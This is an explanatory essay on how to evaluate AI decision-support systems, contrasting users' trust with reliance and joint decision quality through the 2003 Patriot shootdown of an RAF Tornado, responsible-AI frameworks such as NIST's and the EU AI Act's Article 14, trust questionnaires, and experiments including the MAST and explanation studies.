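# Trust, reliance and joint performance as measures for evaluating AI decision support

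## What trust, reliance and automation bias mean

An AI decision-support system gives a person a recommendation, a score or an answer and leaves the final decision to that person. Airport officers use such systems to compare a traveller's face with an identity document, and pathologists use them to look for tumours. Anyone deciding whether to adopt one wants to know whether people will make better and safer decisions with it than without it. Evaluators have often approached this question indirectly, by asking users whether they trust the system. Critics of this approach would rather test the decisions themselves. The disagreement is partly about words, because people use "trust" to mean a feeling, an action or a quality of the machine, and any of these can be present without the others.

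### The Patriot shootdown of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky and its software classifies them. The crew can then authorise each launch or set the system to fire automatically. The software used in 2003 applied criteria programmed by engineers, so it was not AI in today's usual sense. But when the crew authorised each launch, they used the software's classification to make the decision themselves, as people do with AI decision support.

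On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile battery detected a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight at them. They received no reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew had about a minute to respond, and they launched a missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

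A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trust in it, whether or not anyone trusts it. Patriot's properties were mixed. The RAF board found Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles far too broad, because they covered weapons available worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq. A descending Tornado met those criteria. Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, which it was assigned to counter in the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine enemy missiles that threatened defended areas, and judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success.

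The operators' trust is harder to establish. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but that is better evidence of how crews were trained than of whether this crew trusted the system. A crew that had doubts might also have fired, with one minute to act and no answer to the IFF query. Reliance means acting on advice, and the crew is on record as having acted on the classification.

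Other factors also affected the outcome. The Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery had not loaded one set of IFF codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew saw little of the wider air picture. The same launch would have counted as a success if the symbol had represented a real missile. If the battery crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

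Retellings often include a second shootdown, of a US Navy F-18. For instance, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, describe operators approving the system's recommendation in the deaths of both British and American aircrew. But Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the F-18 was shot down after radar interference produced a false missile track and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Nobody approved a recommendation to fire at the F-18, so only the Tornado shootdown is a case of decision support.

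### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Most later work starts from the definition of trust in Lee and See's (2004) review of research on trust between people and between people and machines. *Trust in Automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to become vulnerable, or as the state of already being at risk through one's own choice.

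Lee and See preferred to define trust as an attitude rather than a behaviour because of a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. For example, an operator who believes that a system's past alarms were correct feels confident in it, intends to act on the next alarm, and does so unless something prevents it. Trust is the operator's confidence in the system, and reliance is acting on the alarm. A researcher who defined trust as the behaviour would confuse it with the effects of workload, time pressure and the operator's self-confidence, which also influence what the operator does.

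Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Operators may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. A doctor may think highly of a detection program and still read every scan in full because the hospital requires it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they think little of. Orders can also change reliance suddenly. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, which ended the crews' reliance on the software for firing decisions, whatever they thought of it. By Hawley's account, the units launched nothing more in that campaign.

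Self-reports can even suggest the opposite of what people do. Lee and See cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred an automated aid to a human one, but were more likely to reject help from the automated aid.

If trust is an attitude towards something with real capabilities, it can be more or less accurate. Lee and See describe the match in three ways:

- *Calibration* is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them.
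- *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large change in how good the system is produces only a small change in trust.
- *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function, or to a particular moment, instead of to the system as a whole.

Specificity seems the most useful of these for Patriot. Crews had good grounds to trust its handling of ballistic missiles, but much weaker grounds to trust its anti-radiation missile label when many friendly aircraft were flying. An operator with a single level of trust in the whole system could be right on average and still badly misjudge the function in use that night. Lee and See did not equate trust with reliance, but they expected well-matched trust to reduce inappropriate reliance, so they treated trust as something to design for.

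### Misuse, disuse, automation bias and complacency

Much of the vocabulary for faulty reliance comes from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on how people use automation. They call relying on automation too much *misuse*, and neglecting or underusing it *disuse*. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which they attributed to designers ignoring the base rate, meaning how often the condition being detected occurs. When a condition is rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false.

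Patriot crews faced a base rate of this kind. The Defense Science Board compared nine ballistic-missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of error per sighting made the shootdown of a friendly aircraft likely.

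Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people left with the rest of the job. Hawley's history of Patriot describes a good example. Engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing else would be flying. In Patriot, that mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. The same accident can involve both misuse and abuse, and an evaluator who looks only for misuse will tend to find fault with the operator.

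*Automation bias*, a narrower term than misuse, means giving automated advice too much weight against other evidence. Researchers usually divide it into errors of commission and errors of omission, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did in a 1999 paper. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an error of commission as following an incorrect direction from the system, and an error of omission as failing to act because the system gave no alert. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* seems to have made an error of omission when the ship's automated navigation malfunctioned. They did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

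Kahn and colleagues treat the Patriot shootdowns as errors of commission caused by automation bias. The Tornado launch was certainly an error of commission, but it is less clear that the crew was biased, because bias implies that they had other evidence and gave it too little weight. They had very little other evidence. The failed IFF query was consistent with the classification, the crew could not see the wider picture without the missing radio links, and the rules of engagement permitted the launch. The RAF board thought that a better view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft, which implies that contrary evidence existed but was not available to them. Hawley, and Kahn and colleagues, have a stronger case for bias at the level of the Army, which had reports of near misses from the 1991 Gulf War and kept teaching crews to trust the system.

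*Complacency* concerns attention. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, describe it as the state in which people working with AI become poor at detecting errors and irregularities in its output. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed complacency and automation bias together in 2010, and the two overlap because someone who has stopped checking will miss what the system misses. They are still worth separating, because a complacent operator does not look at the other evidence, while a biased one may look at it and still side with the machine.

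Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a "complacency" scale to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high caught 53.4% of its failures and people who scored low caught 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, but said this explanation needed more work. The result comes from one condition of one experiment, so it can't show that trust makes people vigilant, but it does show that an attitude score and a failure to monitor are different things, although both are called complacency.

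### Following advice and following it well

Someone who accepts advice has relied on it, whether or not the advice is correct. *Appropriate reliance*, in a definition Raees and Papangelis take from earlier work, is the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. A crew that approved all 11 would have agreed with the system every time and been right in nine cases, or 82%, even if it could not tell a Tornado from a missile. High agreement and a respectable success rate are therefore possible even when human review catches no errors. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about accurate AI systems. They argue that users can do well by accepting everything, but that doing so is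 mere compliance.

Accepting every recommendation may still be the best policy available if a person cannot tell which ones are wrong, the system is right more often than the person, and a wrong acceptance does no more harm than a wrong rejection. Aircrew flying home past a missile battery would reject that last condition, because a wrong acceptance could get them shot down. "Appropriate" reliance therefore has at least two senses, a good policy overall and good judgement in each case, and a user can have the first without the second.

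Agreement with an AI's advice also does not show whether the advice influenced the person. Someone who would have given the same answer alone has not relied on the advice in any sense that matters to an evaluator.

Teaching people to distrust the machine does not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues contrast Patriot with AEGIS, a similar air-defence system that the US Navy runs with a deliberate preference for human decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending. The crew failed to take in correct information while working under rules meant to prevent people from accepting a wrong classification, as the Patriot crew did.

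### How trust became the usual measure

Researchers began to study trust in machines because it seemed to explain things that engineering could not. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with one another. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han et al., 2025) dates the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's reliance on decision aids. Few publications followed until the mid-1990s. In 2004 Lee and See cited laboratory and field studies in process plants, aviation, shipping and driving, and argued that trust matters most where a system is too complex for its operators to understand fully, an argument that applies readily to modern AI.

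The tradition set out to explain reliance. Judging a system by its trust score goes further, and Salehi and colleagues describe how people came to do it. Many of the instruments are based on the assumption that experts' trust in a technology they have used is some indication of its trustworthiness. Some practitioners then equate high trust with high trustworthiness, although most specialists on trust are careful not to. A questionnaire is also cheap, and it can be used without ground truth (the correct answer for each decision).

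Measures of appropriate reliance are much newer. Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments from 2018 onwards that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and found 22 that met their criteria, most of them published between 2023 and 2025.

Patriot crews surveyed in early 2003 would probably have given the system high trust scores, given how the Army trained them. Tests and exercises had provided better warnings. Hawley writes that operational tests after the 1991 war had already produced some of the same kinds of incident, and the Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises. But the case for withdrawing Patriot altogether was weak, because it also stopped the ballistic missiles aimed at the areas it defended. Trust scores, counts of good and bad reliance, the quality of joint decisions and the harm that follows from those decisions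 can each lead to a different conclusion about a system like this, so an evaluator has to decide which of them should determine whether it is used.

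## What responsible-AI frameworks ask evaluators to show

Evaluators rarely choose their measures freely, because buyers and regulators often want evidence that a system meets a published framework for "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI. Most of the requirements in these frameworks concern the system itself. Critics charge that the frameworks lead evaluators to measure trust when they should be testing decisions, which is true of a few passages and of some ways of using the frameworks. A more serious weakness is that an evaluator can meet nearly all the requirements without finding out how well people make decisions with the system.

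### The main texts and their legal force

The most general guide in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards. Under this voluntary framework, organisations *govern* AI risk through policies and roles, *map* the setting and its risks, *measure* those risks, and *manage* what they find. NIST is now revising the framework.

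The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has a shorter text, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It contains five non-binding principles for trustworthy AI, which ministers last revised in May 2024. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019 and a self-assessment checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, in 2020.

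Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is the only one of these texts with the force of law, and it does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law that postponed it, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to another law firm, Cooley.

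US defence bodies use the term "justified confidence". The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, devoted a chapter of its 2021 final report to justified confidence in AI systems. The Department of Defense's 2022 responsible-AI strategy aims to give operators enough familiarity and skill with AI to reach it. Defence writers also use the term "calibrated trust", which means calibration in Lee and See's sense.

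| Text | Properties of the system | Attitudes and knowledge of users | Behaviour of users | Outcomes of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The main subject: seven characteristics | Operators' proficiency; public trust only as a hoped-for result | Oversight procedures; plans for handling overrides | Benefits, costs and harms, with a human baseline; no set test |
| EU guidelines and checklist | The main subject: seven requirements | Knowing that one is dealing with AI | Human oversight; procedures against over-reliance | Well-being of society and the environment, in general terms |
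| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system | Understanding of its limits; awareness of automation bias | Ability to override or stop it; a double check for remote biometric identification | Lower risk as the aim; no measure |
| OECD principles | Robustness, security, safety, transparency | Understanding of capabilities and limits; trust in the preamble only | Capacity for oversight and override | Benefits to people and the planet; no measure |
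| US defence phrases | Performance in tests, as grounds for confidence | Confidence or trust that fits the evidence | Skilled operation | Not part of either phrase |

### Properties of the system

NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should work accurately and dependably, endanger nobody, and withstand attacks and unexpected events. People should be able to find out how it works, make sense of its output and hold someone accountable for it. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly. Users' trust is not on the list, and users' opinion of a system may not reflect whether it has these qualities. AI HLEG's seven requirements include many of the same qualities, and add human agency and oversight, and the well-being of society and the environment.

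The measure function lists 13 things for an organisation to do when it evaluates a system for these characteristics. They include demonstrating that the system is valid, reliable and safe, and examining its security, privacy and fairness. The organisation should also provide evidence of performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, and its evaluations with human subjects should represent the relevant population. None of the 13 items mentions the decisions people make with the system.

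An evaluator could reasonably read the item on deployment conditions as covering the decisions people make with the system, because a person always decides when a decision-support system is in use. But another evaluator could test the software alone on realistic cases and claim to have met the same requirement. A face-matching program might then pass based only on its own error rate, even though the officer at the desk decides who gets through.

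### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, whom the Act calls providers, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14* page). Providers must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

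Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that people may rely on the output automatically or too heavily. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names. It singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

This duty concerns what overseers know. A provider could plausibly try to meet it with a page in the manual and a slide in the training course, and the article does not require a count of how often overseers accept wrong advice. An overseer cannot tell which recommendations are wrong just from knowing that people tend to defer to machines. The Act does not cover military systems, but the Tornado shootdown illustrates the difficulty. A warning about automation bias would not have given the Patriot crew the contrary evidence they lacked.

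*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also criticises the Act for placing the awareness duty on providers. It concludes that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty would be hard to enforce. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls much of the context. If a bank gives its loan officers three minutes per application and asks them to justify every disagreement with the software, they will probably agree with it too often, even if the provider's warning is clear.

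The word "effectively" supports a stricter reading. If overseers approve nearly every wrong recommendation, their oversight is hardly effective, whatever they know about their own biases. A regulator could therefore demand evidence that they catch errors. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias, as an open challenge, and predicts that compliance tests will be complex. Providers preparing for December 2027 have reason to collect such evidence, but Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch.

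Article 14 also regulates how deployers use remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. They may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many false matches the second check stops, which depends on how independent the two checkers are. Suppose each checker misses one false match in five. Both will miss the same one in 25 if their misses are unrelated, but if the same strong resemblance fools both of them, the pair may do little better than one checker alone.

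AI HLEG's checklist similarly prompts developers to consider whether end users might over-rely on the system and whether procedures exist to prevent this. A developer can answer by describing a procedure without showing that it works.

### Outcomes of decisions

NIST comes closest to asking for evidence of joint performance, the quality of the final decisions people make with the AI. It says measures of accuracy should take "human-AI teaming" into account. It also says that managing the risks of a system meant to augment or replace human decisions requires a baseline for comparison, but warns that this baseline is hard to construct because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

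In an appendix on human-AI interaction, NIST notes that in some conditions, such as judgements based on perception, the AI can amplify a person's biases and lead to more biased decisions than either would make alone. The combination can also perform better if organisations take account of such effects when they design the team. This is a strong reason to test the person and the AI together, because tests of the AI alone cannot establish how good their joint decisions will be.

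But NIST lists these points as matters for further research and asks for little based on them. It says that data on how often and why people overrule an AI "may be useful to collect and analyze". Such data would need careful interpretation, because a low override rate could mean that the system is nearly always right or that nobody is checking.

NIST, following an international standard, defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Decision support is intended to help someone decide, so a strict evaluator would have to test whether it helps. But an organisation writes its own requirements. If it specifies a risk score that is 90% accurate and arrives within two seconds, the software can pass validation without any evidence about the people who read the score.

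One of the OECD's AI principles lists augmenting human capabilities among the benefits that AI should bring. The natural way to check this is to compare people's decisions with and without the system, but the principle doesn't prescribe a test for this benefit or for the others it covers, such as enhancing creativity, reducing inequality and protecting the natural environment.

Some of this vagueness is reasonable. NIST wrote its framework for every sector and every kind of AI, including video compression models, whose output nobody uses to make decisions, so it would make no sense to require tests of joint decisions in every case. This reason applies less to Article 14, because the legislators singled out decision support and still asked only for awareness.

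### From trustworthiness to trust

Some passages support the critics' charge. In its executive summary, NIST predicts that managing the risks of AI will enhance trustworthiness "and in turn, cultivate public trust". The OECD preamble describes trust as "a key enabler of digital transformation", and the expert group behind the principles was asked to find ones that would foster trust in AI and its adoption. NIST also states that transparency, by promoting understanding, "increases confidence in the AI system", but the effect on confidence depends on what people learn. An honest account of a system's errors should lower the confidence of anyone who thought it infallible, and an evaluator who treated rising confidence as the sign of good disclosure would rate that account poorly.

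Even so, these passages predict only that trustworthy systems will win trust. They do not claim that a trusted system must be trustworthy, which does not follow, because trust has other sources, such as training in the case of the Patriot crews. NIST itself warns risk managers that people may assume AI works well in all settings, and may see it as more objective than humans whether or not it is. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note for a critical infrastructure version of the framework, Sheh and Stanley (2026) focus on trustworthiness itself, writing that adoption in high-stakes settings relies on AI systems "being worthy of trust".

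NIST's prediction is also about the public's trust, whereas evaluators of decision support usually question operators. Someone who cites the framework to justify a survey of operators' trust is therefore measuring an attitude instead of the system's properties, and measuring it in operators instead of the public.

Confusion between trust and trustworthiness is easier to find in how people use trustworthiness criteria than in the requirements themselves. For example, Salehi and colleagues validated a US checklist, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), by testing whether its ratings rose with users' trust.

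*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from two conferences on the ethics of AI, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). It notes that writers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for a person's perception of it. An evaluator who has to demonstrate trustworthiness can therefore find a published definition that a questionnaire about users' perceptions would satisfy. The review's own criteria also link the two ideas, since it accepted papers that were not mainly about trustworthiness if the findings helped to explain it "and, ultimately, user trust".

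Mehrotra and colleagues screened 235 papers that contained the word "trustworthiness" and reviewed the 43 that engaged with it closely enough. Their main finding was that this research often stressed technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions. If evaluators work the same way, they are more likely to test the software alone than to substitute users' opinions for a test. Neither approach produces evidence about the decisions people make with the software. The search would have missed studies that measured people's reliance without using the word "trustworthiness", so we can't tell from the review how common such studies are.

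The defence phrases are harder to misuse, because a survey in which 90% of operators report confidence cannot show that the confidence is justified. An evaluator also has to measure how well the system performs and compare that with the operators' confidence, preferably for each function separately. Even a perfectly calibrated operator, who correctly believes that the system's warnings are right seven times in ten, may not know which ones are wrong.

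### The policy case for caring about trust

Even policymakers who distinguish trust from trustworthiness have reasons to care about trust. The most practical is that trust affects whether people use AI systems. The National Security Commission on AI argued that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them, Congress will not fund them and the public will not support them. Much can be lost when people ignore good advice. If pathologists ignore a program that finds tumours they miss, patients do not benefit from its accuracy.

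A test of joint decisions would detect much of this loss without measuring trust, because when pathologists ignore good advice, they make errors the system could have prevented. Trust scores can then help explain the result by distinguishing pathologists who doubt the program from those who have no time to open it. A trust survey might also give early warning that pathologists intend to leave the program switched off in ordinary work, which a test may miss because trial participants usually have to look at the advice.

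Legitimacy is a separate matter because it concerns people who may never use the system. NIST points out that the people a system could harm are not always its direct users. Someone who loses a benefit after an AI recommendation has an interest in knowing how the decision was made and being able to contest it, and the OECD asks for information that would let such people challenge the output. People may reject a system that decides well if they had no say in it, or may want a person to answer for the decision even when the AI decides better than a person would. Public trust is relevant to an official deciding whether to introduce such a system, and a survey is a sensible way to measure it. The survey has to include claimants, because caseworkers' trust scores don't show whether claimants trust the system.

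Neither argument shows that more trust is good in itself. If a system worsens decisions, wider use spreads the harm, and a reassuring public campaign can raise trust without improving anything. Trust is worth promoting once there is evidence that the system is trustworthy, and for decision support that evidence has to include what people do with the advice.

### Compliance without a test of joint decisions

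Suppose a city buys an AI system that recommends which benefit claims to investigate, leaving a caseworker to decide. An evaluator using these frameworks could assemble an impressive file. It would contain the software's accuracy on a representative set of past claims, overall and for different groups of claimants, and reports on security and privacy. It would also include screenshots of the panel that explains each recommendation and the button that overrides it, a training module on automation bias with attendance records, and a written policy making a named manager responsible for oversight.

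NIST asks organisations to start with the most significant risks, and to document properly any risks or characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. An evaluator could comply with the wording of that provision by noting that the quality of caseworkers' final decisions was too expensive to assess. NIST also says that its list of actions is not a checklist, and an organisation that took seriously the request to start with the most significant risks would put wrong decisions about people's income near the top. But the framework is voluntary, and no regulator will enforce this interpretation.

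The same file is less certain to satisfy Article 14, because a court or regulator might interpret the article as requiring proof that oversight is effective. The file doesn't record what caseworkers did when the software was wrong, so it would look the same whether they caught most of its mistakes or almost none.

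## Measuring trust by questionnaire

The city could give its caseworkers a trust questionnaire and add the results to that file. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. But a questionnaire measures attitudes, and the city wants good decisions about benefit claims. Experiments that recorded both attitudes and decisions suggest that trust scores are much better at predicting whether people accept advice than whether they accept the right advice.

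### Two trust scales and how to score them

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust scale in 2000. They based its 12 statements on groups of words that people link with trust in machines. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), people rated each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system".

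To get a single score, an evaluator subtracts each distrust answer from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then averages all 12 numbers. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, points out that evaluators can also report trust and distrust separately. Jian and colleagues favoured treating the two as a single dimension because people who scored high on trust nearly always scored low on distrust.

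Later studies have not supported treating trust and distrust as a single dimension. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and asked them to fill in the scale. A model with one dimension fitted the answers poorly, and only a model that separated trust from distrust fitted acceptably. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of statements, although "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both. Neither result proves that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, because every distrust statement on the scale is negatively worded, and people who respond differently to negative wording could produce the same pattern.

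The choice of scoring can still matter in practice. Suppose one caseworker finds the software dependable but fears that it harms claimants, and answers 6 to all 12 statements. A colleague with no strong views gives every trust statement a 4 and every distrust statement a 3. When all 12 answers are combined into a single score, the two get 4.3 and 4.4. An evaluator who looked only at those scores would miss the first caseworker's worry, which the city should investigate.

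A row of sixes could also come from someone who agrees with every statement without reading it. Including negative statements limits the effect on the score, because this person would score 6 on a scale with only positive ones. The scale that Chancey and colleagues published in 2017 has this weakness, since all 15 of its items are positive. The items cover three kinds of information on which people base trust: the system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). Separate scores for each can help a designer, since a user may think well of a system's results without understanding how it reaches them. But items about these three things bring the scale closer to measuring perceived trustworthiness than trust itself. Scharowski and colleagues find the same confusion in several questionnaires.

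Researchers often alter the scales. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the original wording, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check that the new version still works. Other researchers write a single question of their own. These practices make it hard to compare scores across studies, and even harder to set a pass mark.

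Scores on the Jian scale do change with a system's quality when people know what that quality is. McGrath and colleagues gave 270 people in the United States a short description of a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. The phone-plan assistant received an average trust score of 3.38 when the description said it had previously recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, and 5.03 when its recommendation had worked out well. The differences for the car and the medical app were similar in size. But these participants read how the system had performed, whereas users of decision support have to work that out from experience, often without learning which decisions were right.

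### The MAST experiments

Salehi and colleagues sought to validate the MAST checklist for trustworthy AI by testing what happens when designers set out to satisfy it. MAST has nine criteria, including how well a system identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty and explains its logic. The criteria are adapted from the standards that US intelligence agencies apply to analysts' reports. A rater scores the system from 1 to 4 on each criterion, for a total between 9 and 36.

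The researchers built two versions of each of two systems, one designed to score high on MAST and the other to score low. The first system, Facewise, compares the photograph on an identity document with one taken at an airport. The low version showed officers only the system's match decision and the document's expiry date. The high version added the system's confidence, warnings about suspect documents and a page of details about how it had reached its answer. With both versions, officers made their own initial judgement before seeing the system's.

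The team recruited 152 officers who screen passengers at three US airports and excluded six for very slow or very inaccurate work, which left 73 for each version. Trust requires some risk, so the researchers told participants that a previous agent had been demoted for failing at the assignment.

The second system, READIT, groups and summarises news articles. Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used it to find a terrorist plot in a fictional city and write a 250-word report. Eleven used the high version and 12 used the low one. The researchers planted misleading documents and scored each report from 1 to 5 by how closely it matched the true plot.

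In the results table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equivalent. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

| Measure | Face matching: high version | Low version | p | Report writing: high version | Low version | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total | 26.5 | 21.0 | <0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Trust (Jian scale) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
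| Trust (Chancey scale) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 |
| Performance (share correct; report score) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.097 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.010 | 274 | 214 | 0.137 |

Officers with the high version of Facewise trusted it more on the Jian scale and spent about 18% longer on each case, but they were not significantly more accurate. Analysts gave the high version of READIT higher trust ratings and wrote worse reports with it, although neither difference was significant. The only significant trust difference among the analysts was on the purpose part of the Chancey scale (4.09 against 2.77).

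Salehi and colleagues suggest that the two scales gave different results for Facewise because only the Jian scale has negative statements, which earlier research had found to draw more varied answers. They may be right, but chance could also explain the different results. The high version scored 0.44 points higher on one scale and 0.26 higher on the other, and with groups of this size the underlying difference could be the same on both.

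### What follows from the MAST results

Salehi and colleagues conclude that MAST is useful for designing systems that people will trust, but that higher ratings may not improve joint performance. The evidence for the first conclusion is good for Facewise, where officers were randomly assigned to see one version or the other. It is weaker evidence that MAST measures trustworthiness. People who rated a system higher on MAST also tended to rate it higher on trust, but they gave both ratings in the same sitting. Their answers about trust, benefit, credibility and risk were so closely related that the researchers could largely reduce them to one average, which rose and fell with the MAST total. Someone who simply liked the system would probably have rated it higher on everything, so the MAST checklist may work much like another opinion survey when users fill it in.

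The second conclusion leaves open whether the extra features helped. Going by the published averages and spreads, the face-matching data are compatible with anything from a loss of half a percentage point to a gain of about four and a half. A gain of four points would be valuable at a busy airport. The report-writing data are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about one on a five-point scale, a range too wide to be useful. The analysts may also have misread a chart that appeared only in the high version. In pilot tests, people thought the size of its bubbles showed how important a topic was, when it showed how often the topic came up.

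The face matcher's low accuracy on difficult faces is a further reason for caution. It was right only about 56% of the time on them, compared with 95% on test data during development, and the researchers chose at least 40 difficult pairs out of 80. Officers who deferred to the matcher on those pairs would have done little better than guessing, so greater trust could have brought little benefit. With a matcher that was right 90% of the time on difficult pairs, the same increase in trust might have raised accuracy.

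This weakens Facewise as evidence that trust and performance are unrelated in general, but somewhat strengthens the case against using trust scores to test quality. Both versions used the same matching algorithm, and officers knew that it could be wrong but not how often. Presenting its output with more information made them trust it more, although its answers on the hard pairs were still close to chance. Some of the added trust may have been deserved, because a warning about an altered document is a real improvement, but a buyer who saw only the trust scores could not have told how much. Salehi and colleagues did not check whether officers' trust matched the system's performance, though they note that the Facewise data might allow it.

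### Trust ratings and wrong advice

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time and separated the cases where it was right from those where it was wrong. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Sixty-five of them saw the AI's recommendation with two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. *Deductive* explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and *inductive* explanations showed four other meals it classed as similar.

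People trusted the AI more with deductive explanations than with inductive ones (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and most preferred the deductive ones. When the AI was right, people were about equally accurate with deductive (81%) and inductive (78%) explanations. When it was wrong, they were right 48% of the time with deductive explanations and 63% with inductive ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly because only one recommendation in four was wrong, which works out to about 73% correct with deductive explanations and 74% with inductive ones. An evaluator who compared overall accuracy would have found no difference, and one who compared trust would have chosen the explanations that left people worse at catching the AI's errors.

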